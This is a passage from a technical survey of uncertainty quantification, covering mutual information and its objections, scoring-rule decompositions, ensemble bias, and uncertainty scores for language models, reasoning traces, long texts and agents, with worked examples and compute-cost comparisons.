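The mutual information in the table is the entropy of the mean minus the mean entropy. To see what this difference measures, start from the entropy of the mean and write out the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k = −(1/M) × Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k

Then replace log₂ p̄_k with log₂ p_mk − log₂(p_mk / p̄_k):

H(p̄) = (1/M) × Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) × Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂(p_mk / p̄_k)

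The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions from their mean. It is never negative and is zero only if all predictions are identical.

A guessing game explains the name mutual information. Someone picks one of the predictions at random, draws a class from its probabilities, and tells you only the class. The mutual information is the average number of bits the class provides about which prediction they picked. If the predictions are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the class nearly always reveals which one they picked, but if the two predictions are identical, it provides no information.

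Mutual information computed from M predictions cannot exceed log₂ M bits, the number needed to identify one of them. The limit is 2.32 bits for five networks, even with 1,000 classes, where the total entropy can reach 9.97 bits. A small ensemble also gives a lower value on average than a large one trained the same way, so a threshold set with five networks may be wrong for twenty.

On the usual interpretation, mean entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. If we knew the correct class probabilities, the only uncertainty left would be their entropy. We don't know which prediction is correct, so we average the predictions' entropies and count the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

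### Objections to the usual reading

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but reject this interpretation. Suppose there are two classes, and let θ be the true probability of the first. A learner that knows nothing about θ might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. We would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the mean entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when a learner is sure that θ is either 0 or 1 and considers both equally likely, even though this learner knows more because it has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

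They also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without widening. They give 0.04 bits for θ uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for θ uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since direct calculation gives 0.039 bits for the first range and 0.043 for the second. The value does still rise, and the rise is clearer for θ uniform between 0.6 and 1, where mutual information is 0.068 bits.

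For the ignorant learner, mean entropy is 0.72 bits, but the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so 0.72 is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so adding training data should not change it. Yet when Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available examples, mean entropy fell in three of four cases. In a similar experiment by de Jong and colleagues it usually rose, possibly because they trained for more epochs on the smaller datasets.

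Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of mean entropy and mutual information. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the mean entropy is 1 bit, the mutual information must be 0. Five barely trained networks that all output (0.5, 0.5) therefore have no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, even though they have learned almost nothing. Wimmer and colleagues argue that ideal measures could not add up this way. Before training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, which is wrong whenever the data are noisy.

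Mucsányi and colleagues found the two components highly correlated for every method they tested, and took this as a failure to separate them. De Jong and colleagues reply that correct estimates should be correlated if ambiguous images are also the ones that a network has learned least about. This is a fair reply, but they go too far in calling a high correlation a sign of a well-calibrated model, because two copies of the same total score would be perfectly correlated without separating anything.

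Their own, more informative test changes one source of uncertainty while trying to hold the other fixed. It varies the amount of training data to change epistemic uncertainty, and the share of randomly swapped labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information fell as the data grew, as it should, and changed relatively little as label noise increased. No method fully separated the two components, and Gaussian logits did considerably worse than the entropy split. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed the test but mean entropy did not. The evidence is therefore stronger for using mutual information as a rough indicator of missing data than for using mean entropy as a measure of noise.

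### Comparing predictions with each other

Mutual information compares each prediction with the average, which amounts to treating the average as the truth. For the pair (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) this is odd, because the average of (0.5, 0.5) is a prediction that neither network makes. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) argues for comparing the predictions with each other instead:

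u = (1/M²) × Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) had already described this expected pairwise divergence as an alternative measure, and noted that it is never smaller than the mutual information. For the conflicting pair it is 3.25 bits, compared with 0.92. It has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if one network gives a class zero probability and another does not. In practice, a single overconfident network can therefore dominate the score.

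Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, treat both measures as approximations of one quantity that nobody can compute, the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model:

CE(p, true) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ true)

where CE(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ q_k. They call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. To get a usable score, an engineer has to decide which model makes the prediction (one fixed network, the average, or a network picked at random each time) and what stands in for the truth (one reference network, the average, or every network in turn). The nine combinations give nine sets of measures. Mutual information is the epistemic part when a random network predicts and the average stands in for the truth.

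If the average fills both roles, the epistemic part is zero by definition, so the conflicting pair has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. The usual split gives 0.08 bits of aleatoric and 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the same predictions and the same total. Aleatoric uncertainty here is a property of the predicting model, not of the image, so reporting these numbers as the amount of noise in the data is misleading.

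Some systems use one network for their answers and run the others only as a check. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend that such a system score the disagreement between that network and the others, because the entropy of the average describes a prediction the system never uses. In their tests, the score that matched how the system predicts ranked errors slightly better.

### Matching the score to the loss

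Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, start from the loss that the user cares about. A proper scoring rule is a loss, such as squared error, for which honest reporting is optimal. For any such loss they define:

total = expected loss when predicting with the average p̄

aleatoric = expected loss if someone first revealed the correct probabilities

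epistemic = total − aleatoric

Epistemic uncertainty is then how much the learner expects to gain from being told the correct probabilities. Each loss gives its own set of formulas, where "mean" is the average over the predictions p:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H(p̄) | mean of H(p) | mean of KL(p ‖ p̄) |
| Squared error (Brier) | 1 − Σ_k p̄_k² | mean of 1 − Σ_k p_k² | mean of Σ_k (p_k − p̄_k)² |
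| Errors counted (zero-one) | 1 − max_k p̄_k | mean of 1 − max_k p_k | mean of max_k p_k − p_c |

In the last cell, c is the class with the highest average probability. The table includes all five aggregators listed earlier. The variance of probabilities is the epistemic measure for squared error.

The choice of loss can change the epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.09 bits under log loss but zero under zero-one loss, which counts errors. Both networks favour the first class, so finding out which one is right would not change the decision. A user who reports the probabilities to a doctor would still want to know how much the networks disagree.

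For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues recommend ranking inputs by total uncertainty, derived from the same loss used to judge the accepted answers. If the average probabilities are correct, the total uncertainty of an input is its expected loss, so rejecting the inputs with the highest values first removes the most loss. A system judged by its error rate should therefore use one minus the largest average probability, and a system judged by log loss should use the entropy. This explains why entropy put two outputs in the wrong order in the earlier 31-class example. The argument does not cover inputs on which the average is badly wrong, which may be the ones that matter most.

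None of these alternatives fully answers the objections of Wimmer and colleagues. The table below gives the epistemic measures for four beliefs about θ, calculated from the formulas above.

| Belief about θ | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
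| Anywhere from 0.6 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Variance stays the same when the belief shifts, which removes one objection. But all three measures are higher for the learner who is sure that θ is either 0 or 1 than for the one who knows nothing. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each class, which shows the classes on which the predictions disagree. With only two classes, however, the variance for each is half the value in the table, so the learners rank in the same order.

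### What the spread of an ensemble estimates

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so they disagree only because of random initial weights and random data order. It is not obvious why their disagreement should measure a lack of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation from frequentist statistics, where uncertainty is measured by how much a result would change if someone collected new data and repeated the whole procedure.

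They first show what mutual information becomes when the number of training examples n is large. With two classes and a true probability p:

mutual information ≈ Var(p̂) / (2 ln 2 × p × (1 − p)) bits

where Var(p̂) is the variance of the predicted probability across possible datasets, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mutual information is 0.007 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.038 bits at p = 0.95. Wimmer and colleagues regard this dependence on location as a defect. Jain and Bates consider it sensible, because if the outcome is nearly certain and the predictions still vary, more data could remove most of the uncertainty. Users who want to know where new data would help have some reason to prefer this view, while those who want a plain measure of disagreement can use the variance.

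Since collecting new datasets is rarely possible, Jain and Bates imitate it with the bootstrap. They repeatedly give the training examples random weights and retrain the network, then compute the mutual information across the resulting networks. They prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian value as n grows. The estimate splits into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random seeds (the network's initial weights and the data order), which is the only part a deep ensemble can capture.

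To measure the two parts, ten networks were trained on each of ten reweighted datasets (four on each of four for ImageNet). The ratio of the data part to the seed part was 0.21 on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on news articles, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on 900 skin lesion images. The mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble was 83–94% of the seed part. These ratios suggest that a deep ensemble captures very roughly four-fifths of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only a little over half on the skin lesions, where data were scarcest.

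Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would, but this is true only of the averaged prediction, which becomes more stable as the ensemble grows. Adding networks does not reduce the score, because it does not make the existing ones agree. Jain and Bates's proof also assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the right probabilities, which they acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks.

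### When all members share a bias

If that assumption fails, every member can be wrong in the same way. For a true value f and predictions μ_m:

average squared error = (μ̄ − f)² + (1/M) × Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, which includes any bias the members share, and the second is the spread of the members' predictions. An ensemble's epistemic score depends only on the second term. For example, if the correct probability is 0.9 and all five networks predict 0.6, the mutual information is zero.

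Shared bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. *Position* (2025) shows this with deep ensembles on a regression task with almost no noise. Where the networks' average prediction was systematically wrong, the networks still disagreed little and overestimated the noise. Each network learns its noise variance from the size of its own errors, so it counts consistent mistakes as noise. If every network is off by 2 on noiseless data, each will learn a noise variance of about 4, and a user will conclude that more data would not help.

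The same paper argues that the problem extends to Bayesian methods, Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap ensembles, because they all constrain the network through priors or regularisation, which introduces some bias. Using different architectures could reveal part of a shared bias as disagreement between predictions. It would do little about systematically wrong labels, because a good network of any architecture would learn the same mistakes.

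## Scores for generated text

All the scores so far are for networks that output one probability distribution over a fixed list of classes. A language model's classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a new distribution over its whole vocabulary for every token it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody can compute the entropy by summing over all of them, as one would sum over a classifier's classes.

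Generated texts also differ from classes in that they are often not mutually exclusive. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is undecided between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Its token probabilities reflect uncertainty only about the wording.

### Token probabilities

The probability of an answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its N tokens, each given the tokens before it:

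p(s | x) = Π_i p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}, x)

One minus this value, or its negative logarithm, can serve as an uncertainty score. The trouble is that long answers get a low probability even if no single token is doubtful. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and fifty give 0.005. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

length-normalised probability = p(s | x)^(1/N)

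The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity is its reciprocal, here 1.11, and the mean negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of the perplexity, so all three rank answers the same way.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 50 tokens at 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
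| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Kuhn and colleagues note that normalising by length has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones on average. On trivia questions, where the reference answer is usually a name or a date, a long answer may be more likely to be wrong.

Normalising can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In the last row, the token at 0.1 might be the year in a sentence about a battle, yet this answer has the best normalised score of the three. One remedy is to give more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MARS that does this.

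Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

u = (1/N) × Σ_i H( p(· | s_1, …, s_{i−1}, x) )

Suppose one token has probability 0.9, another has 0.1, and the model samples the second. The entropy at that position is 0.47 bits, the same as if it had sampled the first. Mean token entropy therefore measures how spread out the next-token distributions were on average, but not whether the sampled tokens had low probability.

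### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups the answers that mean the same, adds up the probabilities in each group c, and takes the entropy over the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

SE = −Σ_c p(c | x) × log₂ p(c | x)

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times:

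| Wording | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 3 | Sydney |

If we estimate the probabilities by counting, the four wordings (with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3) have 1.97 bits of entropy, and the two meanings (7 and 3) have 0.88 bits. More than half of the entropy over wordings therefore comes from different ways of saying the same thing.

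Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which is called mutual entailment. A smaller language model, trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, checks both directions. Its input includes the question, because the word "Canberra" implies nothing by itself. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to test this step, and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Strict mutual entailment separates "Canberra" from "Canberra, founded in 1913", because only the second implies the first. Differences in detail can therefore raise the score even if the answers agree on what the user asked.

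The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues give for this entropy seems to be wrong. As written, it averages −log p(c | x) over the groups found without weighting them, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For two groups with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it gives 1.13 bits, although the entropy is 0.88 bits. They call the estimator unbiased, but an unbiased one would have to weight each group by its probability. Anyone who reuses a published threshold should check which formula produced it.

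The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits as in temperature scaling. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were single tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, halving the temperature would change them to 0.84 and 0.16 and lower the entropy from 0.88 to 0.62 bits. At a temperature of zero, every sample is the same and the entropy is always zero.

Since the samples come from one model, they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as an ensemble tries to. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) includes a question about the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A well-informed model could split its answers evenly between the two and get one bit of semantic entropy. Conversely, a model that gives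 the same wrong answer consistently can have low entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) excludes such errors and aims only at confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

### Graph scores

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers matches. Lin and colleagues object that "Olympia" and "Greece", as answers to a question about Zeus, are neither the same nor completely different. An entailment model can also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the groups depend on the order of comparison. Lin and colleagues therefore keep the similarities as numbers from 0 to 1. They treat the m sampled answers as points in a graph. The link between answers i and j has strength w_ij, the average of the similarity scores in the two directions.

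The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, d_i = Σ_j w_ij, including the link of strength 1 to itself. The score Deg is the average distance between answers:

Deg = 1 − (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j w_ij

The score EigV is a continuous version of the number of meanings. It uses the eigenvalues λ_k of the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W contains the links and D has the degrees on its diagonal:

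EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

A standard theorem explains the formula: the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. Here are both scores for ten answers in two groups:

| Groups | Similarity between groups | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 9 and 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.29 |

When similarities are yes-or-no, EigV equals the number of distinct meanings, regardless of how often each occurs. Deg then equals one minus the sum of the meanings' squared frequencies, which is the total uncertainty for squared error in the previous section's table of losses. Kernel language entropy, described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), converts the same kind of graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to one and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues.

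Semantic entropy, Deg and EigV each give one score per question, so the score is the same whichever of the ten answers a system shows the user, "Canberra" or "Sydney". Lin and colleagues call scores of this kind uncertainty, and call scores for a particular answer confidence. As a confidence score they propose d_i / m, which is 0.7 for each "Canberra" and 0.3 for each "Sydney". There is good reason to use confidence scores in a system that accepts or rejects individual answers.

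In their experiments, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph score. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers. It gives "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is not Paris" a similarity of 0.8, although they contradict each other. A measure based on the absence of contradiction can miss uncertainty when the answers are poor but compatible. One model's answers to why the plague of Athens was so devastating included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These answers are mostly poor but do not contradict one another, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low, while the entailment-based score was high.

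### Self-assessment and probes

A language model can also estimate the probability that its own proposed answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) calls this probability P(True), and the uncertainty score is one minus P(True). The estimates improved when the prompt included several of the model's own samples. Anthropic also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), without reference to any particular answer. These predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

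P(True) is normally the probability the model assigns to the token "True". A user without access to token probabilities can estimate it by repeating the question and taking the fraction of answers that are "True". This method is imprecise. With 100 repetitions, an estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03.

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is simpler still, because the user just asks the model to write down a number such as 90%. These numbers can be very coarse. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence on one dataset clustered at 0 and 1. Almost every threshold then gives the same decisions, so an operator can't make the system slightly stricter.

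A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that earlier sections called features. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fit a logistic regression to the hidden states h of the prompt:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training on questions with known answers sets w and b. Because the probe uses only the prompt, it gives a score before the model has written anything, but the score can't depend on which answer the model then samples. A semantic entropy probe has the same form and a different training target, namely whether the semantic entropy of the question is high or low. It needs no labels of correctness, and it avoids the cost of sampling at the time of use.

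Phillips and colleagues found only moderate rank correlations (0.34 to 0.54) between semantic entropy and the correctness probe, partly because semantic entropy produces many ties. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten samples still have a 35% chance of all agreeing, which makes the score exactly zero. The probe gives different scores to questions tied at zero. Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with a second logistic regression, trained on the same examples as the probe, which they acknowledge makes the combination look slightly better than it should.

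### Access to the model

The scores differ in what they require from the model's operator:

| Score | Required access |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each generated token |
| Mean token entropy | Full distribution at each token |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | Several answers and their token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy with counts, Deg, EigV | Text of several answers |
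| P(True) | Probability of one token, or many repeated answers |
| Stated confidence | Text |
| Probes | Hidden states |

Ou and colleagues list semantic entropy among the methods that need internal access. The original version does, but the counting version used in the Canberra example needs only text and a separate entailment model.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of this. Customers of commercial models have less, and in 2026 OpenAI's rules depend on the model and its settings. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Those would be enough to calculate perplexity and usually to approximate token entropy fairly well. But the list of models in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4.1 nano, and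 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

Token probabilities are harder to get from newer models. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for GPT-5 models. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but the list came back empty when the user also required the output to follow a fixed JSON format. Many programs use this kind of format when they use a model as a classifier. These are customers' reports, and the behaviour may change without notice. OpenAI warns that parameter support can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, so users need to test the exact model and settings they plan to use.

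The evidence for Anthropic and Google is less direct. Kumar and colleagues treated logits and hidden states as unavailable for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they could test only 8 scores on these models, compared with 27 on open-weight models. That was their benchmark setup, and a vendor might still return token probabilities in some other setting. Treating them as unavailable may be too strict for GPT-5.4 if it behaves like GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

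### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before the final answer. This changes what the probability of the answer means. The tokens of the answer come after the trace r, so their probability is p(answer | x, r), whereas the user wants the probability over all the traces that the model might have written:

p(answer | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(answer | x, r)

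Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and after each trace the model gives 99% probability to the answer that trace reached. The answer the user sees will have a token probability of 0.99 whether it is A or B, but the probability of A averaged over all traces is about 0.60.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that take images and text. Reasoning raised the probability of the answer tokens on average, which the paper attributes to the trace gradually converging on a conclusion. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the increase. Including the trace in the sequence probability does not solve the problem. A trace of 2,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about two in a billion, and nearly all of that reduction is irrelevant to whether the answer is correct.

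The direct remedy is to sample several complete traces and compare only their final answers, a method known as self-consistency. Semantic entropy, Deg and EigV then apply to these answers as before. If six of ten traces end in A and four in B, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Ou and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same conclusion through inconsistent arguments, so agreement between the answers does not mean that the traces agree.

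Because sampling complete traces takes a lot of compute, several recent methods aim to get more information from a single trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks token-level uncertainty along the trace. On school mathematics problems, entropy fell towards the end whether or not the final answer was correct, but the average curves for correct and incorrect traces separated in some stretches, and the shape of the whole curve predicted correctness well. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) updates a running confidence at each reasoning step and uses the value after the last step. A parameter δ sets the balance between the current step and the earlier ones. The choice of δ matters in any such scheme. In a simple weighted average with δ = 0.5, a doubtful step ten steps before the end would have a weight of about 0.0005, even if every later step depended on it.

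*TrAC* (2026) asks the model for the answer again from a finished trace and checks whether it matches the original. It uses labelled examples to learn how to combine this check with a summary of the token-level uncertainty. If a trace commits the model to a conclusion, the two answers should often match even when they are wrong, so a mismatch would be more informative than a match. *ChainUQ* (2026) estimates confidence from the model's internal features at the conclusion, then adjusts it according to whether the intermediate steps logically support that conclusion.

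Most of these single-trace scores need token probabilities or internal features from the reasoning. The user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* had to turn reasoning off to get any token probabilities. For a commercial reasoning model, the main remaining options are repeated sampling and stated confidence.

### Long texts

A single score for a long text is too coarse to be very useful. If a biography contains 30 claims and each is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole text has only a 21% chance of being free of errors. A strict threshold would reject nearly every biography, even though a typical one has about 28 correct claims. Scores such as LUQ, which averages the entailment between several sampled long texts, can rank whole texts but do not locate the errors.

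Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, therefore apply the threshold to each claim. The model writes a text and then splits it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains separate claims about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth. The model receives the full list and states a confidence for each claim. It also writes less and less specific versions of a claim, such as "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". Goren and colleagues keep the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold, and delete the claim only if none does. The model then joins the remaining claims into a new text. Another option is to delete the claims below the threshold without trying less specific versions.

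Risk and coverage need new definitions here. Risk becomes the share of claims for which a checker finds no support, and coverage becomes the share of information that remains:

coverage = (information in the new text) / (information in the original text)

A claim is more informative when it could be true of fewer people or things, so "born in London" is more informative than "born in England". A vaguer version of a claim must be at least as likely to be true as the original, but a model's stated confidences may not follow this rule. Goren and colleagues show the model its confidence in the original claim when it scores the vaguer versions, which may help but doesn't guarantee that the scores will be consistent.

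### Agents

An agent is a model that acts in steps, calling tools, asking questions and using the results to decide what to do next. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so a confident final message is weak evidence that the task succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the score should cover the whole sequence of steps, or trajectory, and predict its reward. A single question and answer is then a trajectory with one step.

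This again requires an aggregator, now over steps. Earlier work has used the sum of the step uncertainties, the product of the step probabilities and the worst single step. Take two agents that each make 20 steps:

| Confidence in each step | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The two trajectories get similar scores from the product and the mean, but very different scores from the minimum. The product is correct if every step has to succeed and each probability is conditioned on the earlier steps, but it is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair a mistake. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five language models on four sets of multi-turn tasks with tools, and found that scores based on the token probabilities of actions depended heavily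 on how they were aggregated across turns.

Researchers have also tested two alternatives that avoid combining token probabilities. One runs the agent several times and checks whether the trajectories are equivalent or contain the same actions. The other asks the model to assess its own trajectory. Runs are easy to repeat in a simulation, but not after an agent has actually sent an email or deleted a file. A score computed only after the run is also too late to prevent harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that agents should identify likely failures while they can still recover.

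For agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, Kumar and colleagues studied single clicks. They sample five clicks for each instruction and treat clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same, much as semantic entropy treats two wordings. If four clicks land together and one lands elsewhere, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Errors here also differ in severity. A near miss may do nothing, while a click on an unrelated button can start an action that nobody wanted. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the predicted click c to the centre of the target c*, relative to the target's width w and height h:

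d = ‖c − c*‖ / √(w × h)

A miss of 40 pixels gives d = 2 for a button of 20 by 20 pixels and d = 0.2 for a panel of 200 by 200. They then test whether each uncertainty score also ranks the misses by d. A score can separate hits from misses without ranking the misses correctly.

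## What each method costs to run

Kumar and colleagues sample five clicks to score one, so running the model takes about five times as much computation. Other scores add almost no computation at run time but require several trained networks or thousands of labelled examples beforehand. A comparison therefore has to count extra training, memory, passes per input and labelled data separately.

A deep ensemble of five networks needs four more training runs than a single network, five times the memory and five passes per input, but no additional labels. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 samples keeps only one network in memory and needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but it takes 30 passes per input. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, only temperature scaling, the Laplace approximation, DDU and the Mahalanobis score needed a validation set to fit their uncertainty scores.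 But any method needs labelled examples if the operator wants to set a threshold for a particular error rate.

The number of passes determines the total computation but not always the waiting time. Five networks on five processors can run in about the same time as one. Weiss and Tonella point out that small devices may not be able to run dropout passes in parallel, in which case the user has to wait while they run one after another.

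### The formula and its inputs

The aggregator usually adds very little computation. Entropy over 1,000 classes takes 1,000 logarithms and about as many multiplications. Xia and Bouganis count 4.09 billion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) in one pass through ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Even if a logarithm takes as much computation as 20 MACs, the entropy adds about 0.0005%. Weiss and Tonella therefore advise developers to compute several aggregators from the same predictions and keep whichever works best.

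Feature-space scores can be an exception. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries. Applying its inverse separately for each of 1,000 classes takes 4.2 billion MACs, as much as the network itself. With the Mahalanobis score, all classes share one matrix, so a program can transform the features once and then measure ordinary distances, which takes about 6 million MACs in total. DDU can't do this because it has a separate matrix for each class. At four bytes per entry, its 1,000 matrices would take about 17 GB, compared with 0.1 GB for the network. Storing only half of each symmetric matrix would still take more than 8 GB.

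For most other scores, the computation required depends on how many predictions the aggregator needs. Weiss and Tonella tested up to 50 ensemble members and 100 dropout samples, and found that accuracy on the accepted inputs leveled off at about 20 predictions. The exception was the variation ratio, the share of predictions that disagree with the chosen class. With 20 predictions it changes in steps of 0.05, so an operator may be unable to set the threshold precisely.

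Two other results suggest that large numbers of samples are often unnecessary. Mucsányi and colleagues noticed no difference between 10 and 10,000 samples for a network that outputs a Gaussian distribution over its logits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole text in steps rather than writing it token by token. For these models, 128 samples were usually no better than 16 for estimating a text's likelihood, and took much longer.

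### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a language model receives a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 50-token answer. Sampling ten answers takes much more compute if the server processes the prompt ten times rather than once.

| | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Total | Relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 | 1 |
| Ten answers, prompt processed once | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1.4 |
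| Ten answers, prompt processed each time | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 | 10 |

Vendors often charge more for answer tokens than for prompt tokens. If an answer token costs five times as much, the relative cost of the middle row rises from 1.4 to 2.8. Sharing the prompt also saves a much smaller share of the tokens when the model writes a long reasoning trace. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, one answer takes 3,050 tokens and ten take 21,500, about seven times as many, if the server processes the prompt only once.

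The user's waiting time also depends on whether answers are generated in parallel. *SpanUQ* (2026), which trains a probe to score parts of a text, gives a typical generation time of 2–5 seconds per prompt. Generating its training data, 21 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, took about 40 GPU-hours. That is about a third of a GPU-second for each of the 420,000 answers, presumably because the GPUs worked on many answers at once. *SpanUQ* reports that its probe is 10–20 times faster than sampling methods, but this seems to assume that the samples run one after another. On a server with spare capacity, ten parallel samples might take only a little longer than one, though they would still use the extra computation.

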